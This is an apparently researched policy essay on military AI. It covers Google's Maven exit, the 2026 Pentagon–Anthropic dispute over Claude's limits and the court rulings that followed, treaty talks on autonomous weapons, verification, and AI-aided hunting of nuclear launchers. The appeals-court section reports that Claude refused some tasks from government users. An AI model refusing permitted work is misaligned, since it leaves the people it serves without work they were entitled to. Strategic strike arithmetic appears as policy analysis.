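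In February 2019, some Microsoft staff objected to a contract worth up to $479 million for augmented-reality headsets for soldiers. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, kept the contract and said that Microsoft would not withhold technology from the institutions of elected governments.

Project Maven continued without Google. Other contractors, including Palantir, took over the work. Google had given the Pentagon about nine months' notice, and there is no public measure of how much time, if any, the Pentagon lost.

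Google removed its exclusion of weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after adopting it. Demis Hassabis, who had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, was one of the two executives who announced the change. They wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new principles commit Google to human oversight and respect for international law, but they do not rule out any kind of weapon.

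OpenAI had already moved in the same direction. In January 2024 it removed the explicit ban on "military and warfare" applications from its usage policy, but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril on defences against drones. By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI. The remaining disagreement was about the terms of military work.

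### What Anthropic allowed and refused

Anthropic willingly supplied AI to the Pentagon. The Pentagon began using its Claude models in connection with military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). From March 2025, it used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for Claude Gov permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

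In autumn 2025, during talks with Anthropic about a new Pentagon AI platform, the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth required a similar clause in every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. The computer scientists of the 1980s made a similar argument about missile defence. A company that holds this view could change its mind once the models improve. Amodei also objected to surveillance, partly because of reliability and partly because he thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

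The word "lawful" does little to limit autonomous weapons in the United States, because the Pentagon's directive on them is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. Anthropic's contract would therefore have been stricter than the government's own rules, and officials objected to that. They held that elected leaders and the law should decide how the country fights, and that a supplier should not have a veto.

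The Pentagon also had a practical worry. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. An officer could reasonably object to doing that in the middle of an operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and the court found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

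At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors, none of which had raised those concerns. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because Hegseth would be treating the company as a danger to national security in one case and as essential in the other.

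### The designations

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Department of War. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that let the government keep untrustworthy suppliers out of sensitive systems. Officials normally reserve the label for companies tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting.

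The two sides nevertheless kept negotiating. On the morning of 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in San Francisco over one designation and in Washington over the other. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation challenged there while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought that having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war would be worse than financial harm to one company.

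### The ruling in San Francisco

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing the company for criticising it, and the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

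She also found that the designation did not fit the law behind it, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The government had claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war. The evidence indicated that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, or see what the Pentagon asked it. The government dropped most of this argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

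The dispute before Judge Lin was about the penalties that Trump and Hegseth had added to the loss of the contract. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Lin didn't find that it had to buy Claude.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical software reserves control over lawful military uses. Anthropic's inability to alter Claude remotely doesn't fully remove this uncertainty, because a model can learn to refuse tasks during training, before the Pentagon receives it.

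### The ruling in Washington

In the second case, which centred on training, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. The majority did accept that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

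The majority pointed out that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges inferred that it might also fail in a critical defence system. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer objects in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that Anthropic had later fixed those problems. In the best-documented case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude, which has more restrictions than the military version.

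On free speech, the majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term. It noted that the Pentagon had tolerated the company's AI safety advocacy for years and kept doing business with it. The judges also accepted Hegseth's view that a "clean break" was better than reviewing Claude's uses one system at a time, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

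Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, as covering only deceptive or subversive acts. She wrote that Congress had been worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, not about an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk "being designated a national security threat".

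The two courts' readings of the law are compatible, because the 2018 law has broader wording and the majority in Washington said it did not disagree with the San Francisco decision. Their views of the motive are harder to reconcile. Judge Lin thought the government was punishing criticism, while the majority in Washington thought it was enforcing a contract term. Michael's memorandum mentions both the terms and the criticism.

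In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work done under Pentagon contracts, but other federal agencies can use Claude, and defence contractors can use it for unrelated business.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers nearly every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. By then there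 was no decision and no sign of a settlement. Michael told CNBC the same day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk.

### What rivals and their staff did

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He had a commercial reason to think badly of a rival's deal, and outsiders can't tell whether he was right without seeing the contract and its technical details.

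In March, some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in the Washington case supporting Anthropic's request to suspend the designation. They filed again in April. They were asking judges to protect a competitor's right to set limits, while one of their employers was taking over its business. Their request was much more modest than that of Google's protesters in 2018, who wanted the company to leave military work altogether. Retired senior officers and former service secretaries also supported Anthropic.

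### How good the substitution argument is

Maven is good evidence for the substitution argument. The Pentagon got its software even though Google withdrew, American forces now rely on it heavily, and Google later returned to military work. OpenAI's quick deal is further evidence.

But the Pentagon acted as if Claude were hard to replace. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply it, and American forces used it in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker. News reports in April said that the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, had begun using Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding flaws in software. A large organisation builds its procedures around a tool and has to test any replacement, so switching takes time even if the replacement is just as good.

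By November Michael was saying that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". If so, the switch took less than nine months. He didn't say how well the replacements worked. Most of this disruption came from Hegseth's decision to remove Claude entirely. Anthropic was willing to keep supplying it for everything except the two prohibited uses, and refusing only those would have disrupted the Pentagon's work much less.

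Anthropic's terms might have denied armed forces almost no capability in the short run. The drones that find their own targets in Ukraine need image recognition and navigation, which other companies already sell, and a large language model like Claude is not an obvious tool for steering them. The terms also did not prohibit many uses that could affect strategic stability, including offensive cyber operations and most decision support.

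Refusals would matter more if several companies made them together. Suppose four companies can each supply a good enough model, and each has a 50 per cent chance of refusing some use. The chance that all four refuse is about 6 per cent if they decide independently, but 50 per cent if they all follow the same lead. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters whether staff at rival companies support each other. The government's response also matters, because a company that sees Anthropic penalised has less reason to refuse too.

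It is unclear how strong a deterrent the penalty is. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Yet the company was valued at almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November. A start-up that sells mostly to the Pentagon could not take the same risk.

Refusal can also change the terms on which a government gets AI. The Pentagon used Claude Gov with both restrictions in place for about a year, during which it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance. This is the best evidence that a supplier can obtain limits, though it may only mean that the Pentagon didn't yet want to do what the restrictions prohibited. The limits were also weak, because they existed only in the contract and Anthropic couldn't check whether the Pentagon obeyed them. Anthropic could have strengthened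 them by training Claude Gov to refuse the prohibited tasks. But the majority in Washington treated that kind of training as a security risk, so a company that can enforce its limits more reliably also gives the government a stronger case for excluding it.

The evidence about norms is mixed. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI, including that its systems should be traceable and reliable. Officials were then trying to win back technology companies after the Maven protests, so the protests may well have helped bring the principles about. In January 2026 Hegseth's strategy replaced the language of those years with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Norms like these have some value while they last, but the next administration can drop them, so they offer little protection in a crisis years later.

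Another objection to refusing is that the most careful supplier may leave the work to less careful ones. If Anthropic is right that current models are too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, a company that ignores the problem could build something worse than Anthropic would have. This is a serious argument for staying involved in uses like intelligence analysis, where better software prevents mistakes. It is less persuasive for a use that the careful company thinks nobody can yet make safe, because the company's participation would make that use look safer than it is.

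Better evidence could settle some of this. The Pentagon tests models before it deploys them, so it could compare Claude with its replacements on the same tasks and record how long each system took to switch. If the replacements performed as well within weeks, the substitution argument would be nearly right. Long delays or more errors would mean that refusal hinders the armed forces. For Maven, the equivalent evidence would be records of its accuracy and schedule before and after March 2019.

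To find out whether one company's refusal changes the terms armed forces agree with others, someone would have to compare the contracts that OpenAI, Google and xAI signed before Anthropic's dispute with those they signed after it. If the later contracts contain enforceable limits on autonomous weapons or surveillance that the earlier ones lacked, Anthropic's refusal probably influenced them, even though it lost the business. If they permit all lawful uses without exception, the refusal probably had no such effect. It is hardest to tell whether refusal delayed the armed forces' adoption of a dangerous use, because the companies that refuse and the governments that go ahead both tend to keep the details secret.

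## Whether states can agree on binding limits

When a company refuses military work, the government can still buy elsewhere, but a treaty binds the government itself. Most governments say they want a treaty on autonomous weapons, but after 13 years of talks they haven't begun to negotiate one. The history of earlier bans helps explain why.

### Bans that held and bans that failed

In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Armies gave up little, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead. Many people also found deliberate blinding more repellent than killing. The ban is narrow and still lets armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, although these may damage eyes by accident. It has no inspectors, but armies appear to have complied.

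The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Governments could agree on it partly because many officials thought they were giving up a poor weapon. Germs act slowly, drift with the wind and can infect the attacker's own troops. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the convention but kept making the weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and a Russian president first admitted the truth in 1992.

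Bans on more useful weapons have often collapsed once a war began. An 1899 Hague declaration prohibited projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915 German troops at Ypres released chlorine from cylinders, which were arguably not projectiles, and before long both sides were firing gas shells. In the 1930s the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must see a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Doing so exposes the submarine to attack. The United States accepted this rule but ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

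European armies had large stocks of gas in the Second World War but, unlike in the First, hardly used it on the battlefield, probably because each side feared retaliation. Schelling thought the simplicity of the rule also helped. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he argued that both sides can recognise a rule of "no gas" without discussing it, while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom.

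### What makes a ban workable

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) drew on this history in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*. They argued that governments weigh a weapon's military value against its horror, and that a ban is more likely to work if it draws a clear line, others can detect breaches, and few countries have to agree. They thought a ban on all military AI was probably infeasible but that narrower limits might be possible.

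A ban on all autonomous weapons does badly by these standards. The weapons are becoming more valuable, at least where jamming defeats remote control. It is hard to define which weapons the ban would cover, because homing torpedoes and missiles have steered themselves for decades and armed forces do not intend to give them up. Breaches are also hard to detect. Dozens of countries could build such weapons from commercial parts, so many would have to agree, whereas the main Cold War treaties on nuclear missiles needed only two.

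A ban on autonomous weapons that target people looks more promising. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants to prohibit those designed or used to target humans directly, and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. An autonomous weapon could then not attack a house occupied by soldiers, though a human commander might still be allowed to. Armies would give up less under this ban, at least while remote pilots can still attack soldiers cheaply. But breaches would be no easier to detect, since programmers can retrain software that recognises tanks to recognise people.

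Maas (2019) is more hopeful about norms in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are still only nine. Maas thinks that established norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control. Nuclear weapons also spread slowly, though, because bomb-grade uranium and plutonium are very hard to make. Maas also expects complex military AI to have unforeseen accidents, even with a person nominally in charge. If so, a treaty that merely promised "meaningful human control" might not prevent many of them.

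### The talks in Geneva

The CCW's parties agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has led the work since 2017, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin recount in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026).

The parties decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a decision. If each independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance of agreement would be only about 28 per cent. In practice, small states seldom block a text alone. The most important vetoes come from military powers, and other governments tolerate the rule partly because it keeps those powers in the negotiations.

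In 2019 the experts agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, but they did not agree on whether this required new law. In 2023 the parties gave them until 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a treaty, a set of guidelines or something in between.

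Support has grown for two tiers of rules. The first would prohibit weapons that can't comply with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and others in war, and the second would restrict the rest. But the experts spent much of their time on definitions, because a treaty's coverage depends on them. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", while most states feared that it would leave a loophole for weapons that only injure people or destroy objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify a target as well as select and engage it, warning that the rules might otherwise extend to guided missiles.

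States also disagreed about what the law already requires of people. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that humanitarian law implies a duty of human control and judgement. The United States considered human control and judgement useful guidance for obeying the law, but not legal requirements in themselves.

### The text of September 2026

The experts agreed on a report early on 5 September 2026. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can find, select and fatally attack a target without intervention by a human operator.

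According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair said the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose. He also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group the attackers have chosen themselves. On this reading, a drone that an officer sends after a particular column of tanks would apparently fall outside the definition, while one that searches for any tank would fall inside it.

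Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", but the final text requires only that they operate together. Aurel Sari objects in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this could include a much looser network in which any available sensor passes data to any available weapon. A radar might then be part of an autonomous weapon for ten minutes and not for the rest of the day. The wider definition would make it harder to evade the rules by splitting a weapon into parts, but also harder for a government to know in advance what it has to review.

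The United States and Russia insisted on changes that weakened the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version no longer refers to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, or to whether weapons are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It still affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement.

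States agreed on the wording but not on what the text was for. Human Rights Watch thought it was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, and by then 76 states supported moving to negotiations. Turkey's delegate accepted the report but said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one.

### The review conference of November 2026

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the CCW's review conference open formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press.

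The United States argued that guidelines would be enough because humanitarian law already governs how countries fight, according to a diplomat cited in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). Russia, India and Turkey took a similar view. The law does already forbid indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and general rules don't go out of date as quickly as rules about a particular technology. But governments disagree about how much human control existing law requires, and a treaty would have to settle that question. Countries that lead in autonomous weapons have an obvious interest in leaving it open.

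The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda the same day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail what followed, though Løvold's organisation, Lex International, favours a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the plan's operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.

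On Friday night the plan's supporters made one concession after another. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but it no longer required the instrument to be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its delegation was said to lack instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

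The experts will spend another two years, 2027 and 2028, developing an instrument and will then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to A News. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The mandate goes a little further than the one from 2023, because the experts now have to produce an instrument and not just its elements. But they must still decide by consensus, so the governments that refused to negotiate in 2026 can refuse again in 2028.

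### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block a resolution. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons aren't binding, but the votes show how few states oppose them.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report on states' views |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Two days of consultations in New York |
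| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Complete the elements, with a view to future negotiations |
| October 2026 (First Committee) | 163 | 5 | Unconfirmed | Negotiate an instrument |

The last vote took place in the First Committee, where all members consider disarmament before the full Assembly votes. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution but opposed the next two. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration helps explain the shift. China abstained in 2025.

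Support falls as the commitment becomes more specific. In the autumn of 2026, 163 states voted for negotiations in New York, but only about 100 backed binding rules on a fairly short timetable in Geneva. This is partly because many UN members don't belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A government also risks very little by voting for a resolution, especially if it has no autonomous weapons and expects the major powers to block a treaty anyway.

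Austria and its partners took the issue to the Assembly in 2023 partly because of gaps in the Geneva talks. Kmentt (2026) explains in *Remarks by Ambassador Kmentt at the ASEAN Regional Forum* that those talks concentrate on humanitarian law and neglect proliferation and the effects on peace and security. This omission is serious for anyone worried about nuclear war, because a drone could comply with every rule for protecting civilians and still threaten an enemy's missile launchers.

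### Voluntary declarations

Governments have found it easier to agree on non-binding principles than on binding limits. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it agree to measures such as testing their systems, having senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not.

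The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague in 2023. About 60 states supported a "blueprint for action" in Seoul the next year, but China did not. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed a list of 20 principles. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

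Ukraine's signature suggests that the principles are permissive, since few countries have more reason to make their drones autonomous. The American refusal to sign is more discouraging, because the United States had supported the two earlier texts and these principles weren't binding either.

### Why verification is so hard

A limit on autonomy is mostly a limit on software. Suppose inspectors can examine a rival's 10,000 drones, and 5 per cent contain a forbidden program. If the inspectors check 60 drones at random and can recognise the program, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that contains it. But the owner can install the program the day after the inspectors leave. Rebuilding a banned missile force takes factories and probably years, which gives rivals time to notice and respond, whereas changing the software on existing drones may take only hours.

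Inspectors could instead check things that are harder to change. Scharre and Lamberth suggest limits on a weapon's physical features, on behaviour that other countries can observe, or on computing hardware. For example, a treaty could require every armed drone to have a radio link to its pilot. This would rule out the simplest autonomous drones, but it wouldn't prove that a pilot was using the link. Hardware limits would do little about small drones, which don't need powerful chips.

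Scharre and Lamberth also consider more intrusive inspections that would examine the software itself. Governments have good reason to resist these, because an enemy who knows how a targeting program works may learn how to deceive it. In September, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data, although the report isn't binding. Fujimoto and Benz consider the methods for examining a model immature, so inspecting the code might not settle a dispute anyway.

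Another approach is to investigate attacks after they happen. Under the scheme Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a weapon's owner would record each attack, including the video and the operator's command to fire. A program would turn the record into a short code, called a hash, that would be different if anyone altered the record. The owner would give only the hash to a treaty organisation, which would learn nothing secret from it. If an attack later looked suspicious, the organisation could demand the full record and check it against the hash.

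Such a system would make it hard to invent a human operator months after an attack. It would not prove that the original record was honest, and a government could keep some weapons outside the system. Investigators would also need to link an attack to a particular weapon, perhaps during a war and from a few burnt fragments. Traceability, which the experts dropped from their text in September, would have helped with this.

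Verification matters more when states have more to gain by cheating. Armies have much more use for drones that can resist jamming than they had for blinding lasers, so a government that complied with a limit on such drones would have more reason to suspect its rivals of cheating.

### A treaty without the major powers

States that want a treaty could stop waiting for consensus. Article 8 of the CCW obliges the UN Secretary-General to convene a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties agree to a proposal for one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). A majority is 65 parties, and 70 supported negotiations in September. But some of those 70 may have wanted negotiations that included the major powers, and might not vote for a conference that the United States and Russia oppose.

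The General Assembly is another route. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. The treaty could achieve a lot without those three countries, so they were much easier to outvote than the United States and Russia would be.

The best-known precedent is the ban on anti-personnel landmines. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them, so Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban outside the CCW. They signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out, but its members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in the weapons almost stopped. Even the United States hardly used them for decades, which suggests that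 a treaty can influence governments that never join.

Major powers sometimes join a treaty years after it is made. China and France did not accede to the 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty until 1992. If other states made a treaty on autonomous weapons, a future American or Chinese government could join it. In the meantime, its members could refuse to make or export the weapons.

The landmine treaty has fared worse since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines there, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have withdrawn from the treaty because they fear a Russian attack. Those countries would have at least as strong a reason to keep autonomous drones. Joining a treaty that Russia refused to sign would mean giving up a useful weapon while their most likely enemy kept it, so many of them would probably stay out or leave when the danger grew.

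A treaty signed only by willing states would do much more against the black market that the 2015 signatories feared than in a crisis between the United States and China. If its members included countries that make good sensors, engines and guidance chips, they could refuse to supply anyone who builds autonomous weapons that hunt people. Smugglers would still find commercial parts, but large orders would become riskier and more expensive. In a crisis, the United States and China would each still have to guess what the other's software could do.

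## Whether AI makes nuclear forces easier to destroy

Nuclear strategists worry most about software that could find an enemy's hidden nuclear weapons. A government with such software could hope to destroy nearly all of those weapons in one attack.

Before today's AI existed, Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that new technology was making nuclear forces harder to hide and protect. Governments protect these forces by hiding them, having many of them, and hardening them, for instance in reinforced silos. Greater accuracy has already made hardening much less useful. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a policy brief on the same research, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. Two of the 2017 warheads would have a 99 per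 cent chance if their failures were independent. A government that fears a first strike therefore depends more on hiding its missiles, and AI might make that harder.

### Finding a missile on a truck

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks that drive from one hiding place to another. Such launchers have been very hard to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled badly to find Iraq's mobile missiles, even though Iraq is much smaller than Russia or China. In the late 1980s, the United States paid for research on using the AI of the time to plan nuclear attacks on Soviet mobile launchers, but the technology wasn't good enough.

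A mobile missile launcher rarely travels alone. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) points out that launchers need guards, and that most countries keep the launch crew and the warhead crew apart for safety. These people have to communicate, so an enemy can listen for their radios and look for the convoy with satellites, drones or hacked security cameras.

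AI could help by combining such clues. A faint radar image, a burst of radio traffic and a closed road may each mean little, but together they may point to one launcher. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed this in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. They doubt that AI will end nuclear deterrence. But Winter-Levy said that the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can process, and that finding launchers in it is the kind of pattern recognition AI does well.

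The attacker's speed matters because a launcher can keep driving after a satellite has photographed it. For example, a launcher driving at 50 km/h could be anywhere within 50 km of its last known position after an hour, an area of about 7,850 square kilometres (π × 50²). After ten minutes the area is only about 218 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time, so an attacker who acts six times faster has one thirty-sixth of the area to search or bomb. The launcher has to stay on roads or firm ground, which makes both areas smaller.

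Commercial satellites pass overhead much too rarely for this. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) report in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that Planet's 21 SkySat satellites photograph a given place six times a day on average. In the four hours between photographs, the launcher in the example could reach any point in about 125,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of England. Planet plans to take up to 30 photographs a day, which would cut the gap to 48 minutes and the area to about 5,000 square kilometres. Clouds can still block cameras. Radar works through cloud, but Thomas MacDonald estimates in his MIT thesis, *Hide and Seek*, that a government would need at least 50 radar satellites to track launchers, at a cost of a few hundred billion dollars.

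Even an attacker who knows exactly where a mobile launcher is must allow for its movement while the weapon is in flight. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, describe a RAND model that includes this delay. With a flight time of ten minutes, the attacker needs either three 475-kiloton warheads (each about 30 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb) or five 100-kiloton warheads per launcher. Attacking 100 launchers would therefore take 300 of the larger warheads or 500 of the smaller ones. Accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby would need only one or two warheads per launcher, and if the flight took just a few minutes, even conventional weapons might be enough. But the attacker would first have to move those weapons close to the launchers, and the defender would probably notice.

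### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

A first strike can be very likely to destroy any given launcher and still be unlikely to destroy them all. Suppose a rival has 100 launchers with one missile each, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, about five would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance against each launcher, the chance of destroying them all would still be only about 37 per cent. The attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each to have about a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all.

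The assumption of independence matters a great deal. If the attacker uses one program to look for all the launchers, a single blind spot may hide many of them. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the program has no serious blind spot, in which case the attacker destroys each launcher with 99 per cent probability, and a 20 per cent chance that it has one, in which case the probability is only 79 per cent. The average is still 95 per cent, but the chance of destroying every launcher rises from 0.6 to about 29 per cent. There is also a one-in-five chance that about 21 missiles survive, and the attacker probably can't tell in advance which case it is in.

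Missile defence also helps the attacker by stopping some of the missiles that survive the attack. The table uses an assumed 80 per cent chance of stopping each one, independent of the others.

| Illustrative strike on 100 launchers | Average number of missiles that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance against each, independent | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% chance against each, independent | 1 | 37% |
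| 95% on average, with a possible shared blind spot | 5 | 29% |
| 95% chance against each, plus missile defence | 1 | 37% |

Real defences could do much worse than 80 per cent. They have to hit missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound and tell the warheads from decoys, which usually cost less than the interceptors. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system, costing around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. But five missiles launched in the confusion after an attack are much easier to stop than 100. A defence that could not cope with a full Russian attack might still work against the missiles that survived an American first strike, so Russia and China have good reason to dislike it.

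Few governments would take any of the gambles in the table in peacetime, since one missile can destroy a city. They would also have to trust the software. Lalwani asks whether a president would simply believe an AI system's output on where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

A government convinced that its enemy is about to launch anyway would instead compare the five missiles it would face after striking first with the 100 it would face if it waited. By Schelling's reasoning about first strikes, an attack doesn't have to be perfect to seem better than waiting.

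### Submarines

An attacker would also have to find all of the rival's missile submarines at about the same time. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine would probably defeat the purpose of the attack.

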